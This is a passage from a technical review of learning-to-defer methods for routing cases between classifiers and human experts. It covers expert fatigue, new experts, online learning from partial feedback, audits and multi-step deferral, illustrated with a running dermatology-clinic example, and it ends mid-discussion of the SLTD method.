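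### What to do with the cases nobody can see

By default, lesions that the experts don't have time to review go back to the classifier, including the unfamiliar ones it handles worst. It does even worse if joint training has made it weak on the cases it normally defers. The clinic has three alternatives to this default.

Cases can wait for an expert when delay does little harm and the surge will pass. The clinic can issue a provisional answer in the meantime, as in Lykouris and Weng's model, but only if a later correction can undo the damage from a wrong answer. A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a clinic may be unable to correct a wrong "benign" result because the patient may not come back.

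**A safe default** is a fixed action that avoids the costlier error, such as a biopsy for every unserved lesion or a rejection for every suspicious application. With the costs above, a biopsy has a lower expected cost than dismissing a lesion if the chance of melanoma exceeds 3/103, or 2.9%. For group C, the clinic should estimate that chance from confirmed diagnoses and not from the classifier, which was not trained on such lesions. Biopsies also take up staff time, so this default may only move the backlog from expert review to biopsy. In the fraud results, the default's performance depended heavily on the cost assigned to wrongly rejecting a customer. At the lowest assigned cost, rejecting every flagged application cost about the same overall as using the classifier alone. At the highest, it cost 1.7 times as much in one setting and 3.8 times as much in the other.

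**Declining to answer** means telling the patient or the referring doctor that the clinic has no diagnosis and that the lesion needs attention elsewhere. This is honest when neither the classifier nor the dermatologist can diagnose the lesion, but it helps the patient only if another clinic has room. Leaving declined cases out of the figures would inflate accuracy, just as counting only the cases the classifier keeps does. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to judge whether AI agents are fit for deployment in companies, therefore evaluates the human review path along with the agent. For the clinic, that means following up all 98 unserved lesions and including any errors and delays in the system's results.

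## Keeping up with experts who tire, improve or are replaced

The capacity rules in the previous section treat an hour of a dermatologist's time as equally useful whenever it comes, but an expert's accuracy can change within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly called clear, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Every deferral depends on a comparison between the expert's accuracy and the model's, so a decline like this can make the rule wrong even when the patients, images and correct diagnoses have not changed.

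Whether an expert's fatigue should change the routing depends on how far the expert's accuracy falls. In the dermatology clinic's group B, where the dermatologist is normally right 85% of the time and the classifier 70%, an 11-point drop leaves the dermatologist ahead, but a 20-point drop makes the classifier the better choice. Mou and colleagues call such a reversal a temporal crossing. If the expert is better than the classifier all day, or worse all day, a rule that uses the time of day can route no better than one that doesn't.

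### A rule that depends on the time

When the expert's accuracy varies with the time t and the cases and labels don't, the best rule is to defer when

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

Only the left-hand side depends on t. Mou and colleagues train this rule with the softmax surrogate in EDA-L2D (expert-drift-adapted learning to defer), a system with two versions.

The first version has a single set of class outputs but a separate defer output for each time step, so a session of 50 images needs 50 defer outputs. Each defer output learns from the expert's answers at its step. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time at step 10 and 50% at step 40, and an image's most likely class has a probability of 0.7. At step 10, the ideal defer output is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 and the largest class output is 0.7/1.9 = 0.37, so the system defers. At step 40, the figures are 0.33 and 0.47, so the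 system classifies the image itself.

The second version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier steps into the current one. At each step, the network receives the image's features and a record of whether the expert's last known answer was right. Once deployed, the system can find out whether the expert was right only on cases it defers, so it keeps using the last known result while it handles cases itself.

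### How much came from a learned timetable

The main test used CIFAR-10H, a collection in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images in a known order. Mou and colleagues looked for people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. They found 18, fewer than 1%, and chose three:

- Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. This person passed only six of the ten attention checks.
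- Annotator 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered.
- Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering.

They smoothed each record into a 50-step accuracy curve and used the curve to simulate the expert's answers in training and testing. The table gives system accuracy averaged over the 50 steps. The ordinary system trained on the same answers, but without data on when the expert gave them.

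| System | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| One defer output per step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent, without feedback on the expert | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the recurrent system's score by at most 0.36 points. For annotator 454, the recurrent system outscored the ordinary one by 3.32 points with feedback and 2.96 without it. Most of the gain therefore came from what the system had learned in training about how the expert's accuracy changes over time. This is convenient for a clinic, where biopsy results arrive days later, too late for the system to use during the same shift.

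A timetable of an expert's accuracy works only if the expert keeps to it. Mou and colleagues tested this by lowering the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps at a time. During these dips, the recurrent system's lead over the ordinary one shrank from 3.33 to 2.43 points for annotator 454, from 2.15 to 0.74 for annotator 1004 and from 0.90 to 0.15 for annotator 54. Feedback mattered more during the dips, contributing 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points respectively.

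They also extended the session by ten steps beyond the training length. When annotator 54's accuracy in those steps was 10 points lower than at the end of the original session, the recurrent system did 1.58 points worse than the ordinary one. The version with separate defer outputs, which reused its last output for the extra steps, outperformed the ordinary system in every test of the longer session. Developers have good reason to prefer this version if their experts sometimes work longer than the training sessions.

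Mou and colleagues then replayed the annotators' real answers instead of simulated ones. The recurrent system's gains were 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9). This is useful evidence because real people find some images harder than others, and the simulated experts did not. But Mou and colleagues had drawn each training curve from the same 200 answers they replayed, so the system had already been trained on the ups and downs of the session it was tested on. The test can't show whether annotator 454 would lose concentration at the same point on another day.

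### Drift large enough to matter

The second experiment used CheXpert's chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the working week. The average AUROC over 14 findings was 0.792 with ordinary learning to defer, 0.836 with the recurrent version and 0.837 with separate defer outputs. When the radiologist's accuracy followed a pattern taken from an emergency department, the averages were 0.774, 0.806 and 0.807, in the same order.

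The weekly pattern came from a study that measured how closely trainees' first drafts of 117,402 radiology reports matched the final versions approved by senior staff. The match generally worsened during each day but partly recovered around midday. Because the match doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy, Mou and colleagues rescaled it to lie between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range of individual radiologists' scores on CheXpert. At that scale, the drift was too small to change any deferral decisions over the week, so they doubled the differences between days and multiplied the variation within each day by six, or by three for the emergency department. The resulting accuracies ran from about 50% to 100%.

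They describe this as a stress test, and it shows that the method can follow an expert whose accuracy swings widely. But the need to amplify the drift may be more informative for someone deciding whether to build such a system, because a timetable would have offered almost no benefit on the unamplified curve.

Before adding time to the rule, a clinic should check whether its own dermatologists are more accurate than the classifier at some times of day and less accurate at others. It can do this by giving them lesions with known diagnoses, spread at random over the day. The raw outcomes of deferred cases are unreliable for this check because harder lesions may arrive at certain hours. With 100 lesions from group B in the morning and 100 in the afternoon, a fall in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65 would appear as a 20-point difference, with a margin of about 12 points either way.

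The simulated experts in these experiments also lost accuracy equally on all cases, though Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on how difficult a case is. If a tired dermatologist still recognises ordinary moles but makes more mistakes on rare lesions, the system should withhold only the rare lesions, but it can't detect this difference from a timetable of average accuracy. Mou and colleagues also warn that an employer could use hour-by-hour records of correctness to monitor staff. They recommend using such records only for deferral and letting experts override the system when it takes cases away from them.

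### Fatigue that builds with each deferred case

In Mou and colleagues' simulations, the expert's accuracy at a given step does not depend on how many cases the system has already deferred. If the work tires the expert, though, each deferral lowers the expert's accuracy on later ones. Suppose a dermatologist is right on 90% of the first 50 lesions they review in a day and 70% of any after that. The classifier is right on 85% of the 50 lesions that arrive in the morning and 60% of the 50 that arrive in the afternoon. A rule that maximizes expected accuracy on each lesion separately defers all 100, for an expected gain over the classifier alone of 50 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.10 = 7.5 correct diagnoses. Deferring only the afternoon lesions gains 50 × 0.30 = 15, because the dermatologist is still 90% accurate when reviewing them.

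Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system called FALCON to plan in this way. They model the expert's accuracy after n deferred cases as a warm-up followed by a decline:

w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (n/n₁)², for n up to n₁

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂))), for larger n

Here n₁ is the number of cases at which the expert's accuracy peaks, n₂ is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets its steepness. If accuracy starts at 0.90, peaks at 1.00 after 10 cases and then declines toward a base of 0.70, with n₂ = 75 and k = 0.1, it is 0.85 after 75 cases and about 0.72 after 100.

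FALCON receives the current image and the number of cases the expert has answered so far in the session. It learns by reinforcement learning over many simulated sessions, earning a reward of 1 for every case that ends with the correct label. The developer sets a lower and an upper limit on the deferral rate, such as 55% and 65%, and a penalty grows during training whenever the rate is outside these limits.

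Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four learning-to-defer methods that treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. Averaged over all deferral rates from 0% to 100%, FALCON reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 71.0% for the best other method. On three smaller image collections, its lead was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. When they tested it on CIFAR-100 with three fatigue patterns, without retraining, it led the best other method by 4.6 points under normal fatigue, 4.2 under rapid fatigue and 2.5 when the expert hardly tired. In that last setting, no method that split the cases between classifier and expert did better than giving them all to one or the other, which is consistent with Mou and colleagues' point about crossings.

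In another test, the simulated expert followed a published curve for mammogram readers, whose correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods. However, the test used slides of colon tissue, and nobody knows whether people reading such slides tire in the same way.

The other fatigue patterns all used the two-part formula FALCON was trained on, with different settings. After deployment, FALCON tracks how many cases the expert has answered but not how many were answered correctly, so it can't distinguish a dermatologist who tires quickly from one who doesn't. It also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the expert recovers only between sessions, but the radiology reports behind the CheXpert experiment suggest that a midday break helps.

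A clinic can find out whether time of day or caseload better predicts its dermatologists' accuracy by comparing quiet days with busy ones. If they are about as accurate at three o'clock after 20 lesions as after 60, a timetable is enough. If they are less accurate after 60, the clinic should also revise its plans for a surge. On the busy day in the previous section, the dermatologists took 200 lesions instead of the usual 145, and the calculation of the gains assumed they would be as accurate on the last lesion as on the first.

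### Experts the system has not met before

A timetable or a case counter provides no information about a dermatologist who joined this week. Tailor and colleagues deal with newcomers by giving the deferral rule a second input, a description of the expert. They suggest that a new radiologist could diagnose a few old cases before the first shift. These cases, their correct labels and the newcomer's answers form what they call a context set.

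The paper compares two ways of using the context set. The first, fine-tuning, takes a rule trained for the average expert and trains it for a few more steps on the newcomer's answers. The second uses an encoder, a network that turns each case in the context set into a list of numbers. The deferral rule receives the average of these lists along with the current image, so it adapts without retraining. A refinement gives more weight to the context cases that most resemble the current image. The rule can then still send an expert who is poor overall the kind of lesion they are good at.

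Tailor and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each simulated expert was perfect on a few classes (only one for CIFAR-10 and skin lesions) and less reliable on the rest. The context sets held 50 answers, or 140 for skin lesions. When the experts differed strongly, both methods beat a rule for the average expert, but the lead narrowed as the experts became more alike. The encoder did better than fine-tuning. Five of the ten experts in each test had also supplied training data, so the results don't measure performance on newcomers alone.

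A context set of this size gives only a rough estimate of an expert's accuracy on any one diagnosis. If 140 lesions cover seven diagnoses equally, there are 20 answers for each, and an estimated accuracy of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which is as large as the dermatologist's whole advantage on group B. The system therefore has to rely partly on how accurate earlier experts were. A simple Bayesian estimate does this by adding imaginary past answers to the newcomer's record. Suppose the clinic's earlier dermatologists were right on 85% of group B, and the clinic counts this as 17 right answers out of 20. If the newcomer gets three of the first five right, the estimate is 20/25 = 0.80, still above the classifier's 0.70, so the system defers. If the newcomer has got 30 right out of 50, the estimate is 47/70 = 0.67, so the system uses the classifier instead.

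Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, also describe each expert by an estimated accuracy for every class. They report relative improvements of up to 28% over earlier methods with unseen experts on four medical image datasets. The approach needs enough answers per class. It came last in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to the difficulty of counting an expert's successes separately for each of 100 classes. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses a related problem, where even the experts who supply the training data have labelled only a few cases each. Like DeCCaF, it trains one model for the whole team.

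All of these methods rely on newcomers resembling the experts seen in training. In *Identity-Free Deferral for Unseen Experts*, Strong and colleagues (2026) attribute failures with unusual newcomers to rules that learn patterns specific to particular classes. For example, if every dermatologist in the training data was good at diagnosing melanoma, the rule may learn to defer suspected melanomas regardless of the newcomer's record. Strong and colleagues therefore give the rule the classifier's confidence in its top diagnosis and the expert's estimated skill at that diagnosis, but not the name of the diagnosis. They report better results with unseen experts, including ones unlike the training population, on medical images and on photographs labelled by real people.

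A newcomer may also start work before answering any test cases. In that situation, Tailor and colleagues' encoder left nearly 99% of cases to the classifier, which they regard as the safe choice. In the clinic, it would leave group B to the classifier, and system accuracy would fall from 0.93 to 0.90 if the newcomer is as good as the previous dermatologist. The fine-tuned version would treat the newcomer as average and keep deferring group B, which is more accurate if the newcomer is right on more than 70% of those lesions.

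The same approach could work for a known dermatologist who has improved through training or practice. Mou and colleagues simulated improvement over only ten social media posts, not over months, and the recurrent system gained 0.9 points. The clinic could replace the old answers in the dermatologist's context set with recent ones, including answers on lesions the system normally classifies itself, since improvement on those would otherwise go unnoticed. If the clinic can't spare staff for test cases, the system has to learn from live ones, as the one in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does while experts join and leave.

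## Updating the deferral rule from feedback after deployment

A system that learns from live cases gets much less information than its training set contained. If it defers a skin lesion to a dermatologist, it gets the dermatologist's answer and perhaps, later, a confirmed diagnosis, but it may get nothing for a lesion it classifies itself. If it confidently calls a melanoma benign, for example, the patient goes home and the clinic records no error. Researchers call this partial feedback "bandit feedback" when the system learns the result of the action it took but not of the alternatives.

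Partial feedback can make a mistake permanent. If the rule overestimates a dermatologist's accuracy, it keeps deferring, and the resulting errors correct the estimate. But after an underestimate it stops deferring to that dermatologist, so it gets no further evidence. Suppose a newcomer is right on 85% of group B, where the classifier is right on 70%, and the rule drops any newcomer who gets fewer than seven of the first ten lesions right. The rule will drop about one in 20 newcomers with that accuracy by chance, and never correct the mistake. It will also fail to detect when a dermatologist who really did get worse for a while has improved again.

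### Auditing kept cases

The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of kept cases. If the clinic checks 20 a day, it has 100 after five days. It should expect 5 errors if the classifier is right on 95% of kept lesions, and 15 if accuracy has fallen to 85%, as it did when group C arrived. Because the actual counts vary by chance, an alarm set at ten or more errors would go off in about 3% of five-day periods at 95% accuracy and about 94% of them at 85%.

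The audit also shows which group the errors come from. In the shifted mix, group C makes up a quarter of kept lesions, so about 11 of the 15 errors would come from C. But if C made up only 2% of kept lesions, the sample would contain about two lesions from C, and the expected number of errors would rise only from 5 to 5.8.

To find rare problems, the clinic can sample unevenly and correct for this afterwards. For example, it could take half its audits from the tenth of kept lesions with the highest novelty scores. If it finds 20 errors in 50 lesions there and 2 in 50 elsewhere, the estimated error rate on all kept lesions is

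0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 7.6%

A plain count would give 22%. The dermatologist should also diagnose the audited lesions, without seeing the classifier's answers.

### An algorithm that learns from each case

An audit gathers data for occasional repairs. The online algorithm of Dang and colleagues updates the rule after every case, in six steps:

1. A case arrives, along with a list of the experts who are available. The system can give one of the labels or defer to one of these experts.
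2. The system computes a score for each available action as a weighted sum of the case's features.
3. With probability 1 − γ, it takes the action with the highest score. With probability γ, the exploration rate, it picks at random from all the available actions.
4. It observes the result of that action only. If it gave a label, it learns whether the label was right. If it deferred, it learns whether the expert was right and what the consultation cost.
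5. It divides the result by the probability of the action it took, which compensates for how rarely it tries some actions.
6. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a surrogate for the deferral loss, and shrinks them if they have grown beyond a fixed limit.

With four labels, three experts and an exploration rate of 10%, the system chooses each action other than the one it currently rates best with a probability of 0.1/7, or 1.4%. It therefore multiplies the result of such an action by 70. This makes the estimates right on average, but a single case can change the weights a lot.

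Dang and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the system's expected total loss minus that of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight. They prove that regret after T cases is at most of order T^(2/3), or √T under a further condition. Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the bound on average regret per case shrinks towards zero as T grows.

These figures leave out the constants, which can be large. The bounds also grow with N^(3/2), where N is the number of labels plus experts. With four labels and three experts, this factor alone raises 464 to about 8,600, so the bound guarantees little over 10,000 cases.

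The condition for the faster rate is also very strict. Each label's score is its probability, and each expert's score is 1 minus the expected cost of consulting that expert. On every case, one action must have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score, which is 99% at T = 10,000. Since the label probabilities sum to 1, an expert's share can never exceed half. The condition can therefore be met only when one label is almost certain and every available expert is nearly always wrong or too expensive, so deferral is never worthwhile. Dang and colleagues describe it as a theoretical low-noise case and do not claim that their experiments satisfy it.

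### What a comparison with a fixed rule leaves out

A system can have low regret against the best fixed rule and still perform poorly when conditions change. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 group B lesions. The dermatologist is right on 85% of the first half and 55% of the second, and the classifier is right on 70% throughout. Deferring every lesion to the dermatologist gives 7,000 correct diagnoses, and so does leaving every lesion to the classifier. Deferring the first half and leaving the second to the classifier would give 7,750, so a system with zero regret against the best fixed rule could still make 750 more errors than a rule that switched halfway.

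Dang and colleagues allow time to be a feature, so a fixed rule can depend on it. But if scores are linear in time, the ranking of two actions on otherwise identical cases can reverse only once, so the rule could not adapt to a dermatologist who gets worse and then recovers. Their regret bounds also assume that a single linear rule does as well on the surrogate loss as choosing the best rule separately for each case. When this assumption fails, the bounds include an extra term that may not shrink.

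In one experiment with gradual change, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert was always right on two categories and guessed on the others. During the run, the experts' specialities moved to other categories and their availability varied at random. The system's accuracy kept increasing, and the experts were usually right on the articles it sent them. In a simpler test with fixed specialities, the system learned to avoid an expert who always guessed. Both tests used a baseline that chose actions at random, so they show that the method can adapt, but not that it adapts better than other adaptive methods.

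The algorithm also requires feedback on whether the model was right in each case it kept, which a clinic usually doesn't have. The queueing model of Saketos and colleagues is more realistic because the system learns only from cases that it sent to a person, and only after the review is finished. Lykouris and Weng make the same assumption for content moderation.

### Learning about experts the system didn't consult

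*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to experts who change. Its system, L2D-SLDS, forecasts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and can pay for an expert's forecast to use instead of its own. It always receives the outcome later, but receives an expert's forecast only if it pays for it.

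The developer first fits a model to an archive that contains the outcome and every available expert's forecast for each date. In the model, a hidden shared state makes the outcome and all the forecasts vary together, and a hidden private state for each expert accounts for what is specific to that expert. A hidden regime, such as ordinary demand or a surge, determines how these states evolve and how noisy the observations are.

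Because the model describes how forecasts move together, the system can learn about one expert by consulting another. Within a regime, if expert k's forecast differs from its expected value, the expected forecast of expert ℓ changes by

(covariance of ℓ and k / variance of k) × (k's forecast − its expected value)

Suppose both forecasts have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3. If expert k forecasts 2 degrees more than expected, the system raises its estimate of expert ℓ's forecast by 1.5 degrees and reduces the variance of that estimate from 4 to 4 − 9/4 = 1.75. It can do this even while ℓ is away, so its estimate is up to date when ℓ returns.

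The system then chooses the action with the lowest expected squared error plus fee, without random exploration. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the system's regret can grow as slowly as √T against a much stronger comparison policy, which may choose a different action every round using the same information. The bound has no separate term for how often the best expert changes.

The guarantee requires an accurate model. In one version, a candidate model must be exactly right, and the outcomes must provide enough information to compare the experts' costs. In the other, some candidates must be very nearly right, and the archive must be long enough to distinguish them from the rest. The fitted parameters stay fixed after deployment, so the system can adjust when a previously observed regime returns but may fail in a new one.

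On weather records from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, L2D-SLDS had a lower cost than eight bandit methods. Its lead over the best of them was 9.6% in Jena but less than 2% in the other two cities. In Delhi, where each consultation carried a fee, it consulted an expert in only eight of 472 rounds. In Jena and Melbourne, consultation was free and it consulted an expert in every round, so its lead in those cities came from its choice of expert.

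Two versions of the same system that explored did worse in all three cities. Keeping the estimates for absent experts, instead of resetting them, reduced the cost in Jena only from 2.915 to 2.906. The experts were statistical models fitted to earlier data. People's errors may not be correlated so predictably, and a clinic would have to adapt the method to work with diagnoses instead of numbers.

### Correcting an expert's answer

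An expert who is often wrong can still be useful if the errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) considers a forecaster who follows changes in the weather well but is always too high. Suppose the forecasts are 2 degrees too high, plus a random error with a variance of 0.5. Their average squared error is 4.5, or 0.5 with the bias removed. If the fee is 0.5 and the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 2, the expert's forecast is worth buying only after the bias is removed.

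The system can learn the correction only by asking the expert for answers. Its first corrections are poor, so the expert seems not worth consulting. If the system then stops asking, it never finishes learning the correction. Partial feedback can therefore lead a system to underrate a good expert even without bad luck.

In the proposed method, Response-Aware UCB, the final forecast is

M + Δ(M − h)

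where M is the expert's forecast, h is the system's own, and Δ is a correction that the system fixes before it sees M. In the experiments, Δ is a cubic polynomial. The system learns one correction from each expert's own record and another from all the experts together, and gives more weight to whichever has worked better for that expert. It consults the expert with the highest score if that score is positive, where the score is

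own expected loss − expected loss after correction − fee + uncertainty bonus

The bonus is larger where the system has little relevant data, so the system doesn't rule out an expert after a few bad early results. It also gives less weight to losses observed under high uncertainty, to limit how much unfinished corrections distort its estimates.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T · log(T + 1), measured against using the best expert and the best allowed correction in each round. The proof assumes that errors are bounded, that the outcome arrives every round, and that consulting an expert doesn't affect the outcome. It also assumes that each expert's best correction is a fixed linear function of known features, and that expected losses are linear in such features. An expert whose bias changed without a corresponding change in those features would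 violate this assumption.

On one synthetic stream and three based on weather records, the method had a 2% to 7% lower cost than the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. Most of this gain probably came from correcting those answers, because when Montreuil and colleagues gave other routing methods the same correction procedure, one of them matched the new method on three of the four streams.

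### Asking fewer experts when refitting

A clinic can avoid learning on live patients if it has old lesions with confirmed diagnoses. It then needs only the current dermatologists' answers, and it can choose which answers to collect. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, present a method for this that asks at most one expert about each case:

1. Start with a large set of candidate deferral rules.
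2. For each labelled case, pick one expert at random.
3. Ask this expert with a probability equal to the largest difference between the surviving candidates' losses for that expert on that case. If the candidates agree, the answer would not help to choose between them.
4. If the expert answers, store the result with a weight of 1 divided by the probability of having asked. With three experts and a 0.2 probability of asking the one picked, the weight is 1/(1/3 × 0.2) = 15.
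5. Discard candidates whose weighted loss is clearly higher than the best one's, and continue with the rest.

If some candidate has zero surrogate loss, the expected number of questions grows roughly as √T, whereas asking every expert about every case takes T questions per expert. If even the best candidate has a substantial loss, the number of questions can grow in proportion to T. The proof assumes that at least one expert is right on every case, which group D in the clinic would violate.

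On ten standard datasets, the method matched the accuracy of asking every expert while using less than 40% of the answers. Much of that reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case, which alone cuts the number of answers to 50% with two experts and to under 4% with the 26 experts used for one dataset. DeSalvo and colleagues did not compare the method with asking one random expert about every case. The simulated experts were always right on one class and guessed on the others, which makes their strengths unusually easy to learn.

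The theory also assumes that the cases and experts stay the same during the process. The process never reconsiders a discarded rule, so if a dermatologist changes halfway through, it may have already eliminated the best rule for the new situation. The clinic should start again with the full set of candidates after such a change.

Before choosing any of these methods, a developer should check that the system will receive the feedback the method needs.

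| Method | Feedback on a deferred case | Feedback on a kept case |
|---|---|---|
| Online algorithm of Dang and colleagues | Whether the expert was right, and the cost | Whether the classifier was right |
| L2D-SLDS | The expert's forecast and the outcome | The outcome |
| Response-Aware UCB | The expert's forecast and the outcome | The outcome |
| Queueing model of Saketos and colleagues | The result of the review, after a delay | None |
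| Budgeted querying (on old, labelled cases) | The answer of the one expert asked | Not applicable |

A clinic that receives no feedback on the cases its model decides itself can get the missing information only from an audit or a set of old labelled cases.

### Refit on a window, restart or update continuously

The clinic also has to decide how quickly to discard old data. The simplest choice is to refit the rule regularly on a window of recent cases. Suppose the clinic confirms 20 of the dermatologist's group B answers a day. A five-day window contains 100 answers, enough to estimate an accuracy of 0.85 to within about 7 percentage points. A 30-day window contains 600, which reduces the margin to about 3 points. But if the dermatologist's accuracy drops to 0.60, the five-day average falls to the classifier's 0.70 after three days, while the 30-day average takes 18.

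Another option is to keep all the data until a test detects a change, then discard them and start again. This gives precise estimates in stable periods, but false alarms waste good data. The audit alarm described earlier goes off by mistake in 3% of five-day periods, or about twice a year. The clinic should therefore find out what has changed before discarding anything. If only the dermatologist has changed, the classifier's record is still valid.

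Continuous updating avoids sudden resets, but if the steps shrink over time, the system reacts slowly to a change that comes late. In the version of Dang and colleagues' algorithm with the T^(2/3) guarantee, the step size shrinks as t^(−2/3), so at case 100,000 it is about 1/2,150 of what it was at the first case. A developer who expects changes can set a minimum step size and a minimum exploration rate, but decisions will then be noisier in stable periods and the guarantee will no longer hold.

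The two forecasting studies both compared an ordinary linear bandit, which uses all its past data, with one that gives old data less weight and two that restart when they detect a change. These three alternatives performed worse than the ordinary bandit in 19 of 21 comparisons. Forgetting old data can evidently do more harm than good when data are scarce. But the studies share most of their weather records, and restarting may work better after an abrupt change, such as the arrival of a new dermatologist.

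### Who bears the cost of exploration

A poor choice made for the sake of learning slightly reduces accuracy in weather forecasting, but in a clinic it can harm a patient. At the exploration rate that Dang and colleagues use in their proof of the T^(2/3) bound, about 700 of the first 10,000 cases would get a random action. If the system chooses among four diagnoses and three dermatologists, more than half of those patients would get a random diagnosis. The resulting errors add to regret like any others, although these patients bear the risk and later patients get most of the benefit.

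A clinic can learn most of what it needs without such randomness. It can score the classifier on deferred lesions without affecting anyone's care. To learn how accurate the dermatologist is on lesions the classifier keeps, it can get the dermatologist's opinion as well as the classifier's answer. The dermatologist is 5 percentage points less accurate than the classifier on group A lesions, so sending 20 of them a day to the dermatologist alone would add one error a day on average. If both answer and the clinic investigates disagreements, the patients in the sample should be no worse off.

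The second opinions still take up the dermatologist's time. On the busy day described earlier, when each place was worth 0.195 correct diagnoses, 20 audits would mean about four fewer correct diagnoses among the patients who lost their places. The clinic could do most of its audits on quiet days, but it should keep a few on busy days, since a new group of patients may have made the clinic busy.

Confirming a diagnosis can be harder to justify than getting a second opinion. A biopsy of a lesion that both the classifier and the dermatologist classified as benign puts the patient through a procedure that mainly benefits the clinic. A follow-up visit is less invasive but delays the label by months.

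### Late and wrong labels

Late labels bias updates to the deferral rule if some kinds of result arrive sooner than others. Suppose the dermatologist sees 100 deferred lesions and calls 20 melanoma and 80 benign. Of these calls, 12 of the melanoma and 76 of the benign are correct, so overall accuracy is 88%. Biopsies confirm or refute the melanoma calls within a month, while the benign calls need a longer follow-up. After a month, the clinic has results only for the 20 melanoma calls, which are 60% accurate. A rule updated on these results would stop deferring, because 60% is below the classifier's accuracy of 70%.

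To avoid this, the clinic can wait until nearly all of a week's lesions have labels, then add them all at once. If it can't wait, it can weight each result by 1 divided by the probability that such a result has arrived by now. The weighting fails for benign calls in the first month, when that probability is zero.

Wrong labels can cause similar trouble. If the clinic treats the dermatologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis in its audits, it counts every disagreement as an error by the classifier. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the classifier is right on 95% of kept lesions and the dermatologist on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on

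0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

The audit will then show about 14 errors per 100 lesions instead of 5, close to the 15 it would show with correct labels if the classifier's accuracy had dropped to 85%. The alarm would usually go off, and an automatic update would send these lesions to the less accurate party, whose errors would then be missing from the records.

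## Deferring in tasks of many steps

In the examples so far, a wrong diagnosis harms one patient but doesn't change the next patient's photograph. A system that adjusts a patient's treatment every month, however, affects the situations it will face later, as does a robot or a software agent. One mistake can lead to situations missing from the training data, where both the system's choices and its deferral rule are less reliable. The system can therefore cause a shift even if the patients, equipment and experts stay the same.

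### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the system gets each step right 99% of the time, regardless of what came before. The probability that it makes no mistake is

0.99^20 = 0.82

Reliability may also fall as situations become less familiar. If it is 99% for the first ten steps and 95% for the last ten, the probability of completing all 20 without a mistake drops to 0.99^10 × 0.95^10 = 0.54. Mistakes can also affect later steps. In the worst case, the system gets every step after its first mistake wrong. Even if reliability stays at 99% until that mistake, the expected number of wrong steps then rises from 0.2 to about 2 in a task of 20 steps, and from 0.4 to about 7 in a task of 40. Doubling the length of the task therefore nearly quadruples the expected errors in this case.

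A developer who tests the system on recordings of experts at work can easily miss this. Experts rarely get into the situations that follow the system's mistakes, so the test would show 99% reliability throughout. To find out how the deferral rule behaves after a mistake, the developer has to let the system act and then test the rule on the situations the system reaches.

The calculation is only a rough guide, since a system may notice and repair a mistake, or fail without taking any obviously wrong step. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long computer tasks, reports that software agents often failed because they could not sustain progress, check that they had finished, or finish within budget. A deferral rule that only checks whether the next step looks sensible could let such an agent keep repeating steps without making progress.

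### Deferring now or one step later

Unlike the single-case rule, a deferral rule for a task of many steps has to take into account what happens afterwards. Suppose a patient takes pills for a chronic disease, and a doctor would switch the patient to an injection. The coming month will go equally well either way and is worth 1 point. But continuing the pills carries a 30% risk that the disease becomes resistant, compared with 10% for switching. The later months are worth 10 points without resistance and only 2 with it, even if the doctor takes over as soon as it appears. The expected totals are

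pills: 1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 8.6

injection: 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.2

A rule based only on the coming month will not defer until resistance appears, and by then the doctor can no longer prevent most of the loss.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, propose a method called sequential learning to defer (SLTD) that compares deferring now with waiting one more step. The system's treatment policy is fixed, and SLTD learns only when to hand over. It defers in state s at time t when

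P( V_keep(s, t) < V_defer(s, t) − c ) > τ

V_keep is the expected total of future rewards if the system acts now, and V_defer is the total if the expert acts now. Both allow for further deferrals later. c is the cost of a deferral, and τ is a safety threshold that the developer sets. The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. SLTD estimates it in four steps:

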